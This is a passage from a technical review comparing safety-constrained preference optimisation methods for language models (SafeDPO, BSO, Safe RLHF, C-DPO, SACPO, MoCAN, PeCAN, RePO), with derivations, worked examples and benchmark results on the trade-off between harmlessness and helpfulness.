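On the helpfulness scale, the reference policy scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness scores 10. The reference policy's harmless ratio was 45.5%. In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues report slightly different figures for the same methods, including a harmless ratio of 96.9% for SafeDPO, which gave unsafe responses to 25 of 798 prompts. The reference policy also responded unsafely to 24 of those 25.

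The clearest evidence for the swap comes from comparing SafeDPO with training on the filtered dataset at the same margin. Both methods keep the both-safe pairs and the mixed pairs with a safe winner, and drop the both-unsafe pairs. They differ only in how they treat the mixed pairs whose unsafe response was more helpful, which filtering discards and SafeDPO reverses. Reversing them raised the harmless ratio from 62.1% to 97.2% and lowered helpfulness from 8.8 to 4.9. The reversed pairs probably improve safety this much because they train the model to prefer a safe answer when a harmful one would satisfy the request better.

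A margin cannot replace the swap. If an unsafe response is marked as preferred, the margin enters the loss with the opposite sign and cuts the pair's weight from 0.5 to about 0.00005. This nearly removes the pair from training but does not teach the model to prefer the safe response. Consistent with this, DPO on helpfulness with a margin of 10 had almost the same harmless ratio (51.6%) as filtering without a margin (50.5%).

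For DPO trained on harmlessness preferences, adding the margin raised the harmless ratio by 17 points, closing about five sixths of the gap to SafeDPO, and also made the model more helpful. The swap changes nothing in this data, because the safe response is already preferred in every mixed pair. Kim and colleagues describe the safety gains from adding the margin to the DPO variants as modest and conclude that the swap is the key factor, but this underrates the margin in the harmlessness case.

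With that margin, DPO on harmlessness differs from SafeDPO only in that it keeps the both-unsafe pairs and ranks both-safe pairs by harmlessness instead of helpfulness. The difference in ranking probably explains much of SafeDPO's lead in helpfulness, 4.9 against 3.4. The experiment does not show which of the two differences accounts for the remaining 3.4-point gap in the harmless ratio.

A developer with only helpfulness preferences and safety labels therefore needs the swap. A developer who already has harmlessness rankings can get most of the safety improvement by adding a margin to ordinary DPO, but the model will probably be less helpful.

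SafeDPO also trains faster, taking about 23 minutes compared with almost ten hours for Safe RLHF. Across three random seeds, its average cost was −6.23 with a standard error of 0.13, so its results do not seem to depend on the choice of seed. It also refuses harmless requests more often, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a consequence of strict safety.

### Choosing the size of the margin

Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO with margins of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The harmless ratio was high at all five, and even without a margin it was comparable to Safe RLHF's 89.0%. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful. They recommend values between 0 and 10.

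Their explanation is that a large margin keeps the weight on mixed pairs close to 1, so training keeps pushing down the probability of unsafe responses with constant force. Rafailov and colleagues' baseline, which had no fading weight, broke down for a similar reason. However, a margin of 10 also keeps the weight close to 1 for a long time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weights for margins of 10 and 50 differ by less than 1% until the gap exceeds 50. If the larger margin caused the loss of helpfulness, the gap must have grown well beyond 50 for many pairs. Developers can check this by logging the gap during training. If the gap is still growing quickly when the text begins to deteriorate, the margin is too large.

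SafeDPO uses the same margin for every type of harm. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that treating safety as a single quantity produces models that look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a few categories. Their method sets a separate constraint, with its own adaptive margin, for each category of harm. The category labels in PKU-SafeRLHF would allow this. A model with a harmless ratio of 97% could still fail often in one category.

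### Other models and a different training recipe

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on models of five sizes, using the same settings. The 1.5B and 3B models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and the others are versions of Llama. They measured harmlessness as the average cost with the sign reversed.

| Model size | Harmless ratio | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 96.4% | 6.30 | 4.40 |
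| 3B | 95.5% | 6.07 | 4.43 |
| 7B | 97.2% | 5.92 | 4.86 |
| 8B | 97.9% | 6.44 | 4.29 |
| 13B | 97.0% | 5.57 | 7.60 |

The harmless ratio hardly varies with size, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a particular model. Kim and colleagues give no scores for the other reference policies or for DPO at these sizes, so it is unclear how much SafeDPO improved each model. The high helpfulness score at 13B may come from the larger model itself.

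Cherednichenko and Klypa found a much larger downside when they trained their eight base models with SafeDPO. The next table shows averages over the eight models. Its first four rows are rates of unsafe responses, helpfulness is scored from 1 to 5, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Test | Supervised only | DPO | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Instruct | 45.7% | 9.7% | 3.2% |
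| HarmBench | 39.6% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| AdvBench | 42.6% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 39.3% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Helpfulness, AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Helpfulness, Arena-Hard | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Helpfulness, MT-Bench | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy, MMLU | 59.0% | 54.6% | 49.9% |

On average, SafeDPO was clearly safer than DPO on two of the four safety tests and about as safe on the other two, but it was less helpful on all three helpfulness tests. The results varied widely between models. Qwen-3's accuracy on MMLU barely changed, while Gemma-2's fell from 64.3% to 33.2%. Gemma-2 also scored only 1.7 for helpfulness on MT-Bench, so some of its apparent safety may come from text too poor to be harmful. The probability Gemma-2 assigned to the preferred responses also fell substantially during training, as it did under DPO.

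Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small adapters on compressed models for one epoch, with eight pairs per update and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 200 times the rate in the original experiments. That factor exaggerates the difference, because adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Even so, one epoch could involve up to 3,400 updates, more than five times as many as in the original experiments. In DPO, the shrinking weight limits the damage from a high learning rate or a long run. With a margin of 10, that protection begins only at a very large gap, which could explain why SafeDPO damaged these models more than DPO did.

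They used the default settings from the original work and did not look for a better margin. Their results therefore show that SafeDPO's default margin can be risky to reuse in another training recipe, not that SafeDPO must harm a model's general abilities. They also varied $\beta$ for SafeDPO on Llama-3.1 and found that, as with DPO, it did not predictably control how far the model moved from the reference. However, changing $\beta$ also changes the gap at which the weight falls to one half. This gap is $\Delta/\beta$, so raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers it from 100 to 10.

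### Deriving the margin from a finite penalty

In SafeDPO, the margin is an addition to a loss that is already complete. *BSO* presents a derivation in which it arises naturally. Bregman Safety Optimization starts from a finite penalty: an unsafe response has the reward $r(x,y) - C$, and a safe one has the reward $r(x,y)$. The best policy for a pair then satisfies

$$\beta g = \log \frac{p}{1-p} - C\,(h_w - h_l)$$

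where $p$ is the probability that annotators find $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$. The first term is the gap that ordinary DPO aims for, and the second shifts it in favour of the safe response.

Suppose annotators find a harmful answer more helpful than a refusal nine times in ten, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With $C$ at 1, the penalty is too weak, and the best policy makes the harmful answer more likely relative to the refusal than it was before training. The refusal becomes relatively more likely once $C$ exceeds $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The best gap is about 8 in the refusal's favour with $C$ at 3, and about 78 with $C$ at 10. In this version, the harmful answer keeps a small probability, and the loss has a finite minimum.

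To turn this into a method of training, *BSO* compares two ratios for each pair. One is the odds that annotators prefer $y_l$ over $y_w$, and the other is the model's prediction of those odds:

$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad R_\theta = \exp\!\big(-\beta g - C\,(h_w - h_l)\big)$$

If the two ratios match for every pair, the model is the best policy for the penalty $C$. Training measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence. For a convex function $\varphi$, this is the distance at one point between the function's curve and a tangent drawn at another:

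$$B_\varphi(R_{\text{data}}, R_\theta) = \varphi(R_{\text{data}}) - \varphi(R_\theta) - \varphi'(R_\theta)\,(R_{\text{data}} - R_\theta)$$

The divergence is zero only when the ratios are equal, so every strictly convex function leads to the same optimum. The unknown $R_{\text{data}}$ drops out when one averages over the preference data, leaving a loss that depends only on $R_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta - \varphi(R_\theta) - \varphi'(R_\theta^{-1})\big]$$

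Choosing a logistic $\varphi$ gives $\log(1 + R_\theta)$, which is SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta = C$. SafeDPO therefore belongs to a larger family, and its margin can be interpreted as the penalty for an unsafe response.

The practical method differs from this derivation. A large penalty makes the calculations unstable, so *BSO* recommends swapping and discarding pairs as in SafeDPO, with a moderate $C$ in the loss. The swap replaces a very large penalty, but it leaves no mixed pair in which the unsafe response is preferred. $R_{\text{data}}$ is then zero for every mixed pair, and only an infinite gap can match it. With no finite optimum, $C$ no longer sets how unlikely a harmful response should become and only controls how long the training signal stays strong, as in SafeDPO.

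### Reweighting the mixed pairs

The choice of $\varphi$ matters because it determines each pair's weight during training. In SafeDPO, the weight on a mixed pair can be at most twice the initial weight of a both-safe pair. *BSO* argues that mixed pairs deserve more emphasis and adopts a function known as the scaled Basu's power divergence, which gives the weight

$$W(R_\theta) = \frac{R_\theta^{\,1+\lambda} + R_\theta^{\,-\lambda}}{4}$$

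For both-safe pairs, $R_\theta$ starts at 1 and the weight starts at 0.5, as in DPO. For mixed pairs, $R_\theta$ starts at $e^{C}$, and $\lambda$ controls how fast the weight grows with it. The recommended settings are $C = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. In the next table, the first column is how far $\beta g$ is above or below the margin:

| $\beta g$ minus the margin | Weight in SafeDPO | Weight in BSO, λ = 0.2 |
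|---|---|---|
| −30 | 1.00 | about 10¹⁵ |
| −10 | 1.00 | about 41,000 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.8 |

A mixed pair starts at the first row when $C$ is 30. Its weight there is so large that training is possible only because other settings limit the size of an update; here the gradient norm was capped at 10. The cap shrinks the whole update, so both-safe pairs contribute almost nothing in any batch that also has a mixed pair far below the margin. Therefore, although a both-safe pair starts with its usual weight, the formula does not support the claim that this weighting leaves the training signal for helpfulness unaffected.

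The last two rows show another difference from SafeDPO. After a pair passes the margin, its weight starts to rise again because the term $R_\theta^{-\lambda}$ grows as $R_\theta$ shrinks. For pairs whose labels never conflict, the loss has no lower limit, and training pushes harder on pairs that the model has already learned. In DPO, the weight instead fades as the model learns a pair, which keeps training stable.

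### Results and the useful range of the penalty

*BSO* reports experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. The test used the same reward and cost models as Kim and colleagues. On both models, BSO had the best combination of helpfulness and harmless ratio among the methods compared, which included SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Its advantage was larger on Qwen. With DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, the Llama model trained with BSO scored highest on both measures, while the one trained with SafeDPO was fairly safe but less helpful.

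*BSO* describes its lead in safety most precisely for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where its best setting only slightly exceeded SafeDPO's harmless ratio. The stronger argument for the method is therefore that its models were more helpful. The largest model tested had three billion parameters, well below the 13 billion that Kim and colleagues reached with SafeDPO.

The penalty worked well only within a limited range. On the Qwen model, with $\lambda$ at 0.2, *BSO* compares eight values of $C$ from 5 to 50. Small values kept the model helpful but improved safety only slightly, and 30 gave the best balance. At 40 and above, the model became more cautious and less helpful, and its harmless ratio also fell. If training came close to the theoretical optimum, a larger penalty should never make a model less safe.

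The method was also sensitive to $\lambda$. With $C$ at 30, the best of the six values tested was 0.2. Results declined gradually at 0.3 and 0.5, and both helpfulness and the harmless ratio collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0. *BSO* attributes the collapse to too much emphasis on mixed pairs. Another possible cause is that the weight on pairs the model has already learned rises faster when $\lambda$ is larger. A developer would have to tune both $C$ and $\lambda$ for each new model. SafeDPO has only its margin to tune, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments it stayed safe at every value from 0 to 20.

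## Limiting average harm instead

Most methods with a safety constraint are less strict than SafeDPO and only keep the average cost of the model's responses at or below a chosen limit $d$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

The expected-cost constraint limits the average cost of a model's responses. Very safe responses have strongly negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If 95 responses have a cost of −2 each and 5 have a cost of 20 each, the average is −0.9, and the model meets a limit of zero even though one response in twenty is very harmful.

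Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". It also occurs across prompts. In their example, a model gets a harm score of −10 on one prompt and 5 on another, so it passes with an average of −2.5. Adding harmless prompts to the training mix can therefore loosen the limit on dangerous ones.

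Trained models show the same effect. Kim and colleagues trained one DPO model on helpfulness preferences, with the unsafe winners removed and a safety margin of 2. Its average cost was −0.66, which meets a limit of zero, but 44% of its responses were unsafe.

### Putting a price on harm

The usual way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a price. The Lagrangian subtracts the average cost from the objective, multiplied by a number $\lambda \ge 0$:

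$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is the ordinary RLHF objective with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$, so the best policy has the familiar form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{[r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)]/\beta} \times \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Raising $\lambda$ lowers the average harm. The right value is the smallest one that meets the limit, which is zero if the model meets the limit without a penalty.

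The next table applies this to the request to read a sister's diary, using the same rewards, reference policy and $\beta$ as before, plus invented costs.

| Response | Reward | Cost | No limit | Average cost at most 0 (λ ≈ 0.13) | Average cost at most −1.7 (λ ≈ 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests talking to her (safe) | 0.2 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Declines in one sentence (safe) | 0 | −2 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
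| Explains how to open the lock (unsafe) | 0.4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Says to take it while she is out (unsafe) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.005 |

With a limit of zero, the best policy still gives an unsafe response 46% of the time. Lowering the limit to −1.7 cuts this to less than 1%, but the model then declines 73% of the time. Under SafeDPO's hard rule, it would decline only 12% of the time and otherwise suggest talking. The difference arises because the average also counts how much safer one safe response is than another. A strict limit on average harm can therefore make a model less useful than a ban on unsafe responses would.

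### Safe RLHF and its cost model

Safe RLHF introduced this approach to language models. Dai and colleagues started from the rule that every response must have a cost of zero or less. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible response is safe.

The method needs a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model $C$ learns from safer-than labels and safety labels together. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the *more harmful* response, its loss is

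$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two responses in order, and the other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Suppose both responses are unsafe and the model gives them costs of 3 and 1, for a loss of about 0.49. Subtracting 2 from both costs wrongly marks the milder response as safe, because its cost falls below zero, and the loss rises to about 1.75. Comparisons alone could not detect this error, because the first term stays the same.

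A cost model trained on data from all three training rounds ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly and classified 85.8% of single responses correctly on test data pooled from those rounds. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less.

During training, PPO updates the language model while a separate rule adjusts $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also process images, gives the rule as

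$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

where $J_C$ is how far the average cost is above the limit, estimated from recent responses, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.1, an average 2 above the limit raises $\lambda$ to 1.22, and an average 3 below it lowers $\lambda$ to 0.74. Harm becomes more expensive when there is too much of it and cheaper when there is little.

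After three rounds, annotators judged 2.45% of the model's responses harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. They also rated the model much more helpful. Part of the improvement probably came from new data, because from the second round onwards researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training set.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values 1 and 2 did worse than an adjustable $\lambda$. In theory, some fixed value should lead to the same best policy as an adjustable $\lambda$. Either that value was not among the seven, or adjusting $\lambda$ helps for a practical reason, such as keeping training stable.

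### C-DPO: relabelling the pairs

PPO is expensive and can be unstable, so several groups have adapted DPO to the same constraint. The difficulty is that the recorded preferences do not reflect the combined score $r - \lambda c$. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this by relabelling the data. Their method, C-DPO, repeats these steps:

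1. A reward model and a cost model score both responses in every pair, and each response gets the combined score $r - \lambda c$.
2. A random draw picks the preferred response, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the combined scores.
3. DPO trains the model on the relabelled pairs.
4. The trained model writes new responses, and the cost model estimates their average cost.
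5. If the average is above the limit, $\lambda$ goes up. If it is below, $\lambda$ goes down.

At the end, the developer keeps the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit.

Suppose a harmful response has a reward of 4 and a cost of 5, and a safe response has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With $\lambda$ at 0, the harmful response wins 95% of the draws. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, so the harmful response still wins 55%. With $\lambda$ at 1, the scores are −1 and 3, and the safe response wins 98%.

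Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails and tested it on 2,000 prompts, with five responses to each. The table shows averages, with the spread of the costs after the ± sign.

| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.78 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
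| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

Liu and colleagues call the model with $\lambda$ at 0.4 the best, because it has the highest reward of the models whose average cost meets a limit of zero. But its average cost is only just below zero, and its costs vary widely. If the costs followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 16.70, about 49% of its responses would be unsafe, compared with about 22% for the model with $\lambda$ at 1. The selection rule therefore picks the riskier model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their objective gives little weight to this variation. The comparison with Safe RLHF is also inexact, because that model started from a different model, Alpaca-7B.

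### SACPO: helpfulness first, then safety

Stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimisation (SACPO) needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, observed that the exponential in the best policy splits into two factors:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{best policy for helpfulness}} \times\; e^{-\lambda\, c(x,y)/\beta}$$

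The first factor is the target of ordinary DPO on helpfulness. The second has the same form as another round of DPO, with the helpful model as the reference policy and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Developers can therefore train for helpfulness, freeze the result, and train again on labels showing which response is safer.

In the diary example, training for helpfulness gives the probabilities in the "No limit" column. With $\lambda$ at 0.13, the safety step multiplies the odds of declining by about 14 and the odds of suggesting a talk by 3.7. It divides the odds of the two unsafe responses by the same factors. Rescaling then gives exactly the probabilities in the column for an average cost of at most zero.

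The two steps can use different prompts and different kinds of data. Wachi and colleagues also tried Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. It worked well for the helpfulness step but much worse than DPO for the safety step, and they do not know why. The order of the steps makes no difference in theory, and in their experiments the two orders mostly gave comparable models, with a noticeable gap at one setting.

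SACPO does not adjust $\lambda$ during training, so Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for $\beta/\lambda$. P-SACPO, a variant that needs less computation, trains one deliberately cautious model and averages its weights with those of the helpful model. Developers can then adjust the balance between safety and helpfulness by changing the proportions, without further training. Safer-than labels do not fix a zero point for harm, so developers using either method cannot tell from the training data whether the model meets a particular limit. They have to measure harm separately.

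Wachi and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model can exceed the limit, but it contains a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the combined error in the estimates of reward, safety and $\lambda$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an error of 0.5 gives a factor of about 22,000, so the bound guarantees little unless the estimates are very accurate.

The researchers tested the method on Alpaca-7B with pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model, using 129 harmless prompts to judge helpfulness and 83 dangerous ones to judge safety. Training with DPO for helpfulness and then for safety produced models that beat Safe RLHF on both measures. The separate prompts matter because in early tests on dangerous prompts, GPT-4 rated safe models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were.

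### MoCAN and PeCAN: finding λ before training

C-DPO needs a full training run for each value of $\lambda$ it tries. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) also point out that C-DPO's update can push $\lambda$ below zero, which would make training reward harm. They instead calculate $\lambda$ once, before training the final model.

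This is possible because the best policy for any $\lambda$ is just a reweighted version of the reference policy. Developers can sample responses from the reference policy, score them, and work out what the average cost would be for each $\lambda$. Huang and colleagues do this by minimising

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(c(x,y) - \bar{c}_{\text{ref}} + b\big)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

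where $\bar{c}_{\text{ref}}$ is the average cost of the reference policy and $b$ is the required improvement on it. The function is convex, so the search is easy. In the diary example, the reference policy has an average cost of 1.0. Requiring an improvement of 1.0 is therefore the same as setting a limit of zero, and the minimum is at $\lambda \approx 0.13$.

MoCAN, the model-based version, scores the samples with a reward model and a cost model. It then relabels pairs by the combined score, as C-DPO does, and runs DPO once. PeCAN, the preference-based version, replaces the scoring models with two extra language models trained with DPO, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It uses their log-ratios as the scores, so it needs three DPO runs.

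Huang and colleagues calculated $\lambda$ from 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, $\lambda$ tended to be too high, especially for large improvements. The safety improvements they predicted for MoCAN closely matched those of the trained models, which nearly met their constraints. But they used the same cost model to choose $\lambda$, label the pairs and measure the result, so this match shows only that the optimisation worked as intended. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN was the safest method at any given level of helpfulness, and PeCAN was slightly worse.

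| Method | Scoring models | Language models to train | How developers set λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward and cost | One per round, with PPO | Adjusted throughout training |
| C-DPO | Reward and cost | One for each λ tried | Adjusted after each run |
| SACPO | None | Two, one after the other | By trial |
| MoCAN | Reward and cost | One | Calculated before training |
| PeCAN | None | Three | Calculated before the last run |

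### A test by the developers of SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues compared their own method, SafeDPO, with two competitors, MoCAN and PeCAN. They trained the competitors with the official code and its original settings, then scored all three methods with the same judges.

| Method | λ | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 5.97 | 40.5% | 1.64 |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 6.51 | 40.1% | 1.59 |
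| MoCAN | 0.9 | 6.02 | 45.1% | 0.91 |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 5.97 | 49.8% | 0.24 |
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 5.35 | 48.4% | 0.38 |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 0.85 | 87.9% | −3.94 |
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 0.61 | 90.6% | −4.33 |
| SafeDPO | – | 4.86 | 97.2% | −5.92 |

No MoCAN model had an average cost below zero, and PeCAN became safe only by losing most of its helpfulness. At $\lambda = 1.0$, PeCAN's average cost was well below zero, but about one in eight of its responses was still unsafe.

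These results look much worse than those of Huang and colleagues, partly because the measures differ. A response can be judged safer than the original model's response and still be unsafe. Kim and colleagues also used a different cost model from the one that guided MoCAN's training. SafeDPO started from a model with extra fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF, while MoCAN and PeCAN started from plain Alpaca-7B. The table is good evidence that MoCAN's safety gains depend on the judge, but it is not a controlled comparison with SafeDPO.

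### Should a model be allowed any harm?

Kim and colleagues argue that even small violations can be serious in safety-critical uses, so limiting the average is not enough. Their data also support the idea that averages can mislead. In one test, the judge was a cost model very similar to the one used to train Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF had a much lower average cost than SafeDPO (−11.8 compared with −7.7) but more than twice as many unsafe responses (8.75% compared with 4%).

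An average limit has advantages over the hard rule. It can treat mild harm as less serious than severe harm, and one wrong safety label does not rule out a good response. It also lets developers accept a very useful answer that is slightly risky. For example, a list of household chemicals that are dangerous to mix protects most people who ask for it but could help a few cause harm.

The choice of method may matter less in practice than in theory. In a study by Kim and colleagues, five annotators rated 200 responses from each method. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. These differences are too small to favour either method.

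A limit on average harm can also work much like the hard rule. If every unsafe response has a harm score of 1 and every safe one a score of 0, the average score is the share of unsafe responses. A limit of 0.01 then allows at most one unsafe response in a hundred, and safe responses cannot offset harmful ones. The weight $\lambda$ plays the same role as the finite penalty $C$ in Kim and colleagues' proof, and as $\lambda$ grows without bound, the method approaches the hard rule. However, this scoring no longer distinguishes mild harm from severe harm.

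Peng and colleagues' rectified policy optimisation (RePO) keeps that distinction by replacing the cost with $\max(c, 0)$, so an unsafe response counts in proportion to its harm and a safe one counts as zero. In the diary example, a $\lambda$ of 0.7 brings unsafe responses below 1%, and the model suggests talking 88% of the time and declines 12% of the time. With the ordinary cost, the model had to decline 73% of the time to reach the same level of safety.

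Peng and colleagues tested RePO on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint made the model no safer, because the constraint was already satisfied, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. RePO uses reinforcement learning, but C-DPO and MoCAN could use the same rectified cost to relabel pairs, since both have a cost model.

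Other researchers have kept a limit on the distribution of costs but made it stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a separate weakness, which is that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that a later method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs and not just its mean. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. Cat-DPO is also stricter, with a separate constraint for each category of harm. The plain average remains common, though, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the standard formulation for experiments on language model safety.

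## Pairs in which both responses are unsafe

Under a limit on average harm, one harmful response can count as worse than another. SafeDPO makes no such distinction and drops every pair of two unsafe responses from its training data. Such pairs are common in datasets whose prompts invite harmful responses. In Kumar and colleagues' audit of PKU-SafeRLHF, a judge model labelled both responses unsafe in 81.9% of the audited pairs, although the share in the full dataset is probably much lower.

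Ideally, a model would learn from such a pair to give neither response. DPO cannot teach this, because its loss depends only on how the two responses compare.

### Why a shared penalty has no effect

Suppose a developer marks both responses as unsafe by subtracting a penalty $k$ from each reward. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_w) - k] - [r(x,y_l) - k]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

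The penalty cancels regardless of its size. DPO relies on the same cancellation to remove $\beta \log Z(x)$, which nobody can compute, so developers cannot avoid the problem without changing the form of the loss.

SafeDPO's margin also disappears for these pairs, because it applies only when the two safety labels differ. If pairs of unsafe responses stayed in the data, SafeDPO would treat them like pairs of safe ones and train the model to prefer the more helpful of two harmful responses.

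When both responses in a pair are unsafe, other pairs for the same prompt can still train the model to prefer a refusal. If one pair ranks a refusal above a vague harmful answer, and another ranks the vague answer above a detailed one, a model that fits both pairs also favours the refusal over the detailed answer. But if none of a prompt's pairs includes a safe response, the data for that prompt doesn't train the model to prefer a refusal.

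### SafeDPO's reason for discarding the pair

In SafeDPO's theory, the difference in reward between two unsafe responses is undefined. Kim and colleagues exclude such pairs because the best policy gives both responses zero probability. However, the best policy also gives zero probability to the unsafe response in a mixed pair (one safe, one unsafe), and SafeDPO keeps mixed pairs. Excluding pairs of unsafe responses is therefore an extra assumption that does not follow from the constraint.

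The finite penalty $C$ that Kim and colleagues use elsewhere in their proof avoids the undefined difference. For two unsafe responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the best policy then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_C(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_C(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The right-hand side does not contain $C$. As the penalty grows, both probabilities shrink towards zero, but their ratio stays the same and still favours the more helpful response.

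In the diary example, instructions for opening the lock make up 62.5% of the reference policy's unsafe responses. With the rewards used earlier and $\beta$ at 0.1, their share rises to 82% at every finite penalty. A developer who followed this theory exactly would make harmful responses rarer, but the remaining ones would tend to be more useful to someone with bad intentions. Discarding the pairs avoids training the model towards that outcome, so it may well be the better choice, but it needs a separate justification.

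*BSO* defends it on practical grounds, arguing that ranking the two responses "contributes no useful gradient signal" because the best safe policy gives both a probability near zero. That may be true at the end of successful training, but at the start the model is a copy of the reference policy and may give unsafe responses most of the time. A both-unsafe pair then has a weight of 0.5, as in ordinary DPO, so it affects the model.

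### How ranking two harmful answers affects refusals

The earlier example with three possible responses illustrates that effect. The reference policy refuses with probability 0.20, gives a vague harmful answer with probability 0.50 and a detailed harmful answer with probability 0.30. This time, the training pair contains the two harmful answers, and the annotator marked the vague one as safer.

Training raises the vague answer's logit and lowers the detailed answer's. If each moves by 1, the refusal's probability falls from 0.20 to about 0.12:

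| Preferred answer | Change in each logit | Refusal | Vague harmful answer | Detailed harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Vague | 1 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Vague | 3 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| Detailed | 1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Detailed | 3 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.96 |

The refusal's own logit never changes. It loses probability because the vague answer gains more than the detailed answer gives up. If $t$ is the distance each logit has moved, the refusal's log-probability changes at the rate

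$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x) = -\big[\pi(y_w \mid x) - \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The refusal therefore loses probability whenever the preferred answer is currently more likely than the other answer. The difference between their probabilities is initially 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, so moving each logit by 0.1 makes the refusal about 2% less likely.

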